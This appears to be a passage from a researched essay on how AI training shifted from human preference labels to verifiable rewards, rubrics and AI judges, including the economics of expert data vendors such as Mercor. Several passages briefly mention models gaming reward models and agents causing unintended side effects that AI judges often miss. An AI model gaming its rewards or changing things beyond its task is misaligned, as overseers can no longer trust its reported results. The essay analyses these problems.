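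The step scores also became less useful as the policy improved. Before reinforcement learning, choosing the solution with the best step scores beat taking Mistral's most common answer on 500 MATH problems (37.3% against 35.1%). Afterwards it did slightly worse (41.1% against 42.3%). The researchers suspected that the reward model was no longer strong enough to supervise the improved policy. A reward model trained on human step labels could have the same problem, and collecting new human labels would cost much more.

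This method relies heavily on a language model, but the label for each step comes from the answer key rather than the model's judgment, so the method needs problems with known answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls human step labels prohibitively expensive at scale and tries to remove the need for an answer key as well, by having a model verify each step. This replaces human judgment with AI judgment, but by then leading developers had found a simpler way to train on mathematics.

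### Checks replace the reward model

*Tulu 3* (November 2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model, gave that approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method keeps a familiar RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. The institute used it for mathematics and for instructions that code can check, and reported improvements on those tasks without losses elsewhere. This stage came after training on preference data and did not replace it.

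In mathematics, programs were already checking final answers in 2023, so verifiable rewards mainly removed the need for human labels on the steps of a solution. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model*, a 2025 survey, therefore overstates the saving in mathematics when it says that these rewards eliminate the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them. People also still prepare much of the material that the checks use. For Kimi K2, released in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot collected some of the science questions from experts and used human-written tests for the programming problems.

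Developers chose to check final answers even though Lightman and colleagues had found that step labels train better reward models than final answers do. Those experiments used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. A process reward model is also still a learned judge, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it brings back the opacity and the openness to gaming that checks had removed. DeepSeek gave similar reasons for avoiding neural reward models when it trained R1 to reason. The cost of human step labels was therefore one reason for the change, but probably not the decisive one at DeepSeek, which didn't use automatic step labels either, though they were available.

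### Rubrics where there is no answer key

A program cannot check most medical advice. In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues proposed using rubrics as rewards to extend reinforcement learning to such tasks. They objected to ordinary reward models because these need many comparisons and tend to learn superficial features, such as length.

OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. The models had instructions to write criteria that reflected expert knowledge, covered different aspects of quality, had weights for importance and made sense when read alone. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to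 avoid overcorrection. The rubric has separate criteria for using the formula, recommending the lower dose and explaining why.

Suppose a simpler rubric gives a weight of 5 to the safe dose, 3 to showing the calculation and 1 to interpreting the patient's test results. The judge marks the first two criteria as met and the third as unmet, so the reward is

(5 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (5 + 3 + 1) = 8/9

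or about 0.89. An answer that gets only the dose wrong earns 4/9, or 0.44. A check on the dose alone would give that answer nothing, and the policy would get no credit for the parts it had right.

The exact weights seem to matter less than the choice of criteria. In one test, a policy trained with a full rubric scored 37.2%, and one trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Using the same general criteria for every prompt also did poorly because they missed what each question required.

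Rubrics produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over AI ratings made without them. These figures come from the version with a single overall mark, so they are not evidence for the weighted sum.

The reference answers may explain much of the improvement. In the smaller HealthBench experiment, rubrics raised the score from 23.9% to 35.9%. A judge that saw the reference answer but no rubric raised it to 31.7%, about two-thirds of that gain. On the main tests, rubrics had only a small advantage over ratings made with a reference answer.

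Gunjal and colleagues worked for Scale AI, which sells human data, including physicians' time, and so benefits if developers believe they need experts. The researchers do stress expert guidance, but they also found that AI-written rubrics worked about as well as physicians', which is less helpful to Scale AI's business.

In their set-up, people could not have done the marking during training. With 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, one pass through the data produces 320,000 answers, and marking an average of 7.5 criteria on each would take 2.4 million verdicts. A physician can write a rubric once, before training, and an AI judge can apply it to every new answer.

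A reward model fitted to human comparisons can also score 320,000 answers without anyone reading them. The need for constant scoring therefore favours any automatic judge, including one trained on human labels. The advantage of rubrics is that they describe the task, so they don't need new comparisons when the policy starts writing differently. Gunjal and colleagues did not compare rubrics with a reward model fitted to human comparisons, so their results don't measure this advantage.

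### Kimi K2 judges its own answers

Moonshot used both checks and AI judgment to train Kimi K2, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). The company used checks for mathematics, logic puzzles and code. For software engineering, it turned problems and proposed fixes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into exercises with tests, and it could run more than 10,000 of these exercises at once. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 judged its own answers.

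K2 first writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as a critic, comparing them in pairs and ranking them using three sets of rubrics. One describes the general values Moonshot wants in an assistant, another is meant to block reward hacking, and human annotators wrote the third for particular kinds of request. Moonshot prepared the critic with a mix of public and in-house preference data.

Moonshot also kept updating the critic during training, using K2's latest answers to problems whose answers a program could check. Practice on these problems was meant to improve the critic's judgment of questions without known answers. Sun and colleagues found that better problem-solvers are usually better judges, which gives this some support. But learning to recognise a correct proof may do little to improve a critic's judgment of short stories.

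The report credits this loop with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want, but its evaluations compare K2 with other finished models, so they cannot isolate the critic's effect. In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 user votes. Because people cast those votes, the ranking can't merely reflect high scores from K2's own critic, though good base training could also explain it.

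According to Kimi's announcement, the model judges its own outputs to provide "scalable, rubric-based feedback for non-verifiable tasks", such as research reports. Scale is a practical reason, but Moonshot still had annotators write rubrics and staff write the first set of prompts for safety training.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends AI judging to agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Moonshot still used rule-based rewards when a program could confirm an agent's success. It added generative reward models for agents that write code, search for information or produce documents and other artefacts. A coding agent might pass every test and still lose marks for ignoring part of the request or making an ugly web page. To limit reward hacking, Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task.

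Its reason for adding the AI judges was that rules struggle to capture such preferences. That explains why checks were not enough, but not why the judges had to be AI, since people can also judge the look of a web page. The argument against using people depends on how long they would take.

### How long does a person need to judge an agent?

An agent can take hundreds of steps on a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, says the high cost of human evaluation led many researchers to use AI judges. This claim is about testing, where people need to judge each run only once, whereas each training step produces new runs.

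*Counsel* (2026) measured how long annotators took to read a complete record of an agent's work and check errors that AI judges had flagged. They took about 20 minutes per record from τ-bench, which tests conversations with tool use, and 30 minutes per record from DA-Code, which tests data analysis. Annotators might need more time without the flagged errors, or less if asked only whether the agent succeeded.

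Suppose a developer trains an agent on 100 tasks per step, with 16 attempts at each. If a person needs 20 minutes to judge each attempt, judging one step would take 533 hours, or more than 13 people working full-time for a week. A run of several hundred steps would take thousands of person-weeks. No plausible fall in wages would make that practical, and training would stop for days at every step unless the developer hired a very large workforce.

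People judge agent tasks slowly but reasonably well. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students in AI agreed on whether an agent had completed a computer task in 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on whether an agent had succeeded at a task on a phone.

Some agreement happens by chance, especially if nearly every run fails. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

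κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About half the phone runs succeeded, so chance agreement would be close to 50%. The observed agreement of 88.4% therefore gives a kappa of roughly 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's labellers and researchers had agreed on only 73–77% of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, where chance agreement is also about 50%.

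Agreement falls when the question is less definite. For *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three people graded 117 agent records on six qualities, such as the quality of the plan, and agreed about 70% of the time on one set and 67% on another. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared one person's labels for what an agent was doing in each step with an AI model's. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, though the sample had only 56 steps.

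| Work | Who judged | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Two people | Did the agent complete the task? | 89–99% (κ 0.77–0.88) |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Two to four people | Did the agent succeed? | 88.4% |
| *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* | Three people | How good was the work on six qualities? | 67–70% |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | A person and an AI model | Was the agent planning in this step? | κ 0.22 |

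Single steps are also harder to judge in agent tasks than in mathematical proofs, where a step is usually either valid or not. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* explains that it is often unclear whether an agent took the right action until the task ends, so researchers estimate an action's value from what happens later. Repeating Lightman and colleagues' project for agents would therefore produce less reliable labels, however much a developer paid.

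### Can AI judges do the job?

AI judges can match people on the simplest question, whether an agent succeeded at its task. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that use phone apps, an AI judge agreed with human annotators on 89% of 128 runs, about as often as the annotators in the other phone study agreed with one another.

AI judges do much worse at noticing damage. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 runs by web agents that experts had labelled. The AI judges that generate text detected needless repetition well, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%. They scored only 27% to 34% on unintended side effects, such as the agent changing something the user hadn't asked it to change. These figures are rough, because only 19 runs had side effects and the judges saw shortened text without screenshots. But training a policy against such a judge would do little to discourage side effects.

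A judge can do better if it inspects the results itself. *AJ-Bench* (2026) compared judges that only read the record with judges that could act in the agent's environment, for example by opening files the agent had changed. Acting improved most results for each of the four additional models tested, but it cost substantially more. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that use graphical interfaces, describes a similar method that improved both the rewards and the agents' success rates, but adds that keeping judges reliable during long training is still an open problem. Judges lose some of their price advantage as they do more of this work, though their cost could rise a lot before it matched that of 20 minutes of a skilled person's time.

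*KLong* (2026) trained agents to reproduce research papers, which can take many hours, using rewards from an AI judge and rubrics. It used a different judge from the benchmark's usual one and checked that both ranked three models in the same order. Three models are too few to show that the judge gives reliable rewards, but the alternative was having experts read whole software projects at every stage of training.

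### Too late for 2022

The difficulty of labelling reasoning and agent tasks can't explain the first moves to AI judgment. Constitutional AI compared short replies to harmful prompts in 2022, and UltraFeedback scored ordinary chat answers in 2023. A person could have read most of them in a minute or two. Meanwhile, OpenAI was collecting a million human labels on mathematical reasoning, so people were still judging some of the most demanding work after AI had taken over easier tasks.

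This explanation fits the timing much better from late 2024. Tülu 3 introduced its verifiable rewards in November, DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, and Kimi K2 and rubric rewards both appeared that July. Tool use shows the change most clearly. In July 2024 Meta described paying annotators to judge Llama 3's messages one at a time as it used tools. A year later Moonshot was generating tool-use tasks with simulated users and more than 20,000 synthetic tools, and an AI judge decided which of the agent's attempts to keep for training.

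Other causes were at work by then. AI judges had become better and cheaper since 2023, and Meta and Moonshot are different companies with different budgets. To separate these causes, a developer would have to give human and AI judges the same budget on the same agent tasks. The human judges would cover very few runs, which is some evidence for the practical explanation.

But the difficulty of labelling reasoning and agent tasks explains new kinds of training better than it explains why AI judges replaced human labellers. People had compared summaries and chat answers in large numbers before AI judges took over some of that work, but they had never scored hundreds of thousands of long agent runs during reinforcement learning. Without AI judges, developers would probably have trained agents only on tasks with automatic checks, or trained them to imitate examples written by people.

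## If AI judges replaced labellers, why does spending on human experts keep rising?

By 2026 an AI model could compare two answers for less than a cent, yet AI companies were spending more on human work. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals to produce training data. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, published in July 2026, put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. That implies about $361 million for 2025, so average monthly revenue more than tripled between 2025 and the first half of 2026.

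About 91% of the half-year's revenue, roughly $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two companies to move to AI judges for safety. If AI judges had replaced paid labellers, these companies should have spent less on people.

### Did customers just change suppliers?

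Some of Mercor's growth probably came from a rival's loss of customers. In June 2025 Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale AI, then one of the largest labelling companies, and hired its founder. Days later OpenAI was ending its work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that several laboratories mostly stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see which data they were buying.

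But other suppliers were growing too. Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters that in 2024 Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion and Scale had $870 million, although Kourabi and Patel put Scale's figure above $1.4 billion. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for Surge in 2025. Scale AI (2026) called 2025 its biggest year for revenue, despite the customers it had lost, but its total includes software applications as well as data.

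Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, grew fastest. The Information reported that Handshake's AI training business had reached nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue reached $3 billion in October 2026.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
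|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $35 million annualized at year's end | About $361 million | $614 million in the first half |
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion | $1.4 billion | – |
| Scale AI | $870 million, or over $1.4 billion | Its highest yet | – |
| Handshake, AI training only | – | $5–10 million annualized in its first months | $550 million annualized in January, later nearly $1 billion |

Most of these numbers are leaks or estimates about private companies, and annualized figures exaggerate what a fast-growing company earned in a year. Still, using the lower figure for Scale, the combined revenue of Mercor, Surge and Scale rose from about $1.9 billion in 2024 to more than $2.6 billion in 2025. Customers moving between the three can't explain that increase. The total also leaves out people whom AI companies recruit directly. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI is building its own human data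 team and that xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since it launched.

### Who receives the money?

Most of the money spent on human experts goes to contractors. Zhou (2026) reports in *揭秘Mercor*, a Chinese-language profile of Mercor, that the company pays them about two-thirds of its revenue, which would be roughly $410 million for the first half of 2026. Handshake's job advertisement *Software Engineer I, Annotations* mentions payments of about $60 million a month to more than 30,000 people. That is around 72% of Handshake's revenue, and an average of up to $2,000 a month per person.

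The average is modest because much of the work is part-time and only some of it pays professional rates. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Zhou describes a Mercor advertisement offering $70 to $80 to lawyers with at least two years' practice in China. Contractors on a Mercor project involving Meta's short videos told Forbes that they had earned $21 an hour and that, when the project ended, they were invited to join another at $16. Mercor disputed the coverage. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts made up only 30% of participants in 2026.

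Some of the money also buys simulated training environments, which are software, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program, where an agent can practise a task and receive a score. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI and found that Mercor, Surge and Handshake now sell environments as well as human-labelled data. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put the price of a good copy of a complex product like Slack at about $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

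The revenue figures don't separate environments from human data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* attributes to Forbes an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but this estimate doesn't separate the two either. The products overlap because an environment needs tasks, each with a prompt and a way of grading the result, and experts often write these tasks for professional subjects.

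### Writing the exam

Zhou explains that on some Mercor projects, a writer prepares a prompt, a rubric and any files the model will need, and a reviewer then approves the task, returns it for changes or gives feedback. If an AI company notices its model making the same mistake in a certain kind of contract, it can order tasks aimed at that mistake. Experts can grade the model's answers themselves, or an AI judge can grade them using the experts' rubric. Mercor has said that AI grading agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time on APEX, its set of tests based on professional work.

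Some tasks take much more preparation. For a software test that Mercor built with the coding company Cognition, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs and hid 10 to 20 lines showing symptoms of a fault among them. They also supplied chat messages, a monitoring system and a reference repair. The agent has to find and fix the fault, and tests or a rubric determine whether it succeeded.

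Kourabi and Patel describe similar duties across the industry: contractors design tasks, write model solutions, specify how to reward an answer and sometimes grade answers themselves. In January 2026 people still wrote most rubrics, although some companies were trying to have AI models write them. Gunjal and colleagues had found that AI-written rubrics could train a model about as well as physicians' rubrics, but only when the AI had a reference answer to work from. Someone has to write that answer, which may be why companies still employ rubric writers.

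Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Meta spent an estimated $8 million on 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, which would buy only 4,000 to 40,000 tasks at those prices. Spending on people can therefore rise while the number of human judgments falls steeply.

A few thousand tasks prepared by specialists may be enough to improve a large model. EconoTimes describes a Mercor guide that reports training a large Qwen model from Alibaba on 1,928 such tasks. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. The result comes from the company selling the tasks, and it doesn't show whether cheaper, AI-written tasks would have worked as well.

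### How much of this is still preference labelling?

Nobody outside the companies can say why spending on human experts keeps rising. The Information describes lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs who "grade the answers AI models generate", but grading could mean choosing the better of two answers to train a reward model, marking an answer against a rubric, or checking whether an AI judge's mark was right.

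Even a count of human comparisons would not settle the question, because developers also use them for testing. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts choose between a model's answer and another expert's. This looks just like preference labelling, but it is meant to measure a finished model.

Lambert says that, apart from preference data, human work now goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do, which fits the descriptions of Mercor's work. Lambert's wording implies that companies still buy preference data, but gives no amount. The available accounts of vendors' work focus mostly on new and unusual products, so they may underrepresent routine preference comparisons.

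### Mixing human and AI labels

If companies do still buy comparisons from people, they need a reason to prefer a human label to an AI label that costs a hundredth as much. Lee and colleagues found that combining the two kinds gave no improvement over human labels alone, so simply mixing them doesn't provide that reason.

*Hybrid Preferences*, a 2024 study led by the Allen Institute for AI, instead examined which comparisons were worth sending to people. The researchers collected human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs of answers and trained reward models on various mixtures of the labels. They then fitted another model to predict how good a reward model each mixture would produce, and used it to choose the most promising mixture. Reward models trained on that mixture did better than those trained on human or AI labels alone.

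Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns, rather than on the hardest prompts. A likely reason is that the AI judge is already right on very easy prompts, while ordinary annotators may be no more reliable than the judge on very hard ones. If so, it would make sense to pay experts to label the hard prompts, but the study did not test this explanation. The study also relied mainly on a reward-model benchmark, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy.

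In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 report from the Chinese company Skywork, people carefully verified the labels on a relatively small set of pairs, and language models used those examples as guidance when labelling many more. The process began with 40 million pairs and produced a training set of about 26 million. The resulting reward models led several benchmarks, although none had more than 8 billion parameters.

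Here people still judged pairs of answers, but each judgment also guided how the AI labelled similar pairs. A company working this way would need far fewer human labels than Meta bought for Llama 2, and would have good reason to pay more for each one.

### From verdicts to standards

One interpretation of the spending is that people now write the standard an AI judge applies, instead of judging the answers themselves. Mercor (2025) compared filing taxes once with teaching a model to file them. Filing is a recurring cost, while teaching is a fixed cost, because a model can apply the knowledge "an unlimited number of times".

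If this is right, spending should shift towards prompts, reference solutions and rubrics, and people should give fewer verdicts for each model trained. Accounts of contractors' work support the first prediction, but there are no figures to test the second.

The argument also seems to predict that spending will level off once experts have written down what they know, but it hasn't. One reason is that tasks stop being useful as the model improves. The usual kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. According to Barber and Denain, developers may drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, and then they need harder ones. Another reason is that many kinds of work are still not covered. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than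 800 occupations in the United States, each with tasks on which nobody has yet tested a model. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, was announcing a $750 million investment in the company.

### Did cheap judging create more work for experts?

Foody also argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. A plausible economic reason is that when one part of a process becomes cheaper, people may do more of it and so need more of the other parts. For example, AI judges made it affordable to mark hundreds of thousands of medical answers during training, which created a use for rubrics that doctors had written or checked.

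The cost of computing strengthens the argument. Mechanize, which sells software engineering tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing to train a model on one task. If the task itself costs $200, doubling its price raises the combined cost by less than 8%. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* concludes that developers should pay for better tasks, which would benefit Mechanize. But buyers also care about task quality. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important feature of a task, and said achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

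On this view, companies that do more reinforcement learning should spend more on experts. OpenAI fits the prediction, since Kourabi and Patel credit much of its recent progress to reinforcement learning and believe it spends more on data than Anthropic and many other labs. They also think Google used relatively little computing power for reinforcement learning, but they give no figure for its spending on experts.

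AI companies also had much more money in 2026, so they may have spent more on experts simply because they were buying more of everything. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development that year, about twice as much as in 2025. Mercor's revenue grew faster than that, but Mercor started small and gained customers from Scale. Showing that cheap AI judging raised demand for experts would require comparing companies with similar budgets that used AI judges to different degrees.

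### A secret worth paying for

The third possibility is that the largest companies never gave up human preference data but don't talk about it. Lambert has reported that they regard it as a competitive advantage, even though AI labels do about as well in academic studies. If this explanation is right, we would expect them to keep buying human comparisons in large numbers, guard them closely and pay extra to keep them from competitors.

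The laboratories do guard their data. Barber and Denain were told that exclusive rights to an environment or task cost four to five times as much as shared ones, and that one reason to do the work in-house is to keep training priorities confidential. The laboratories' retreat from Scale also suggests that they want to protect their data. But these precautions show only that the data is valuable. They make as much sense for rubrics and environments as for preference labels, and the price premium comes from sales of environments and tasks. No comparable premium is known for preference labels.

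The academic studies don't refute the idea either, because they mostly used small models, and human comparisons might still improve a leading model that has no stronger model to judge it. But companies' silence is weak evidence for the idea, because a company that had stopped buying human comparisons would also have reason not to tell its competitors.
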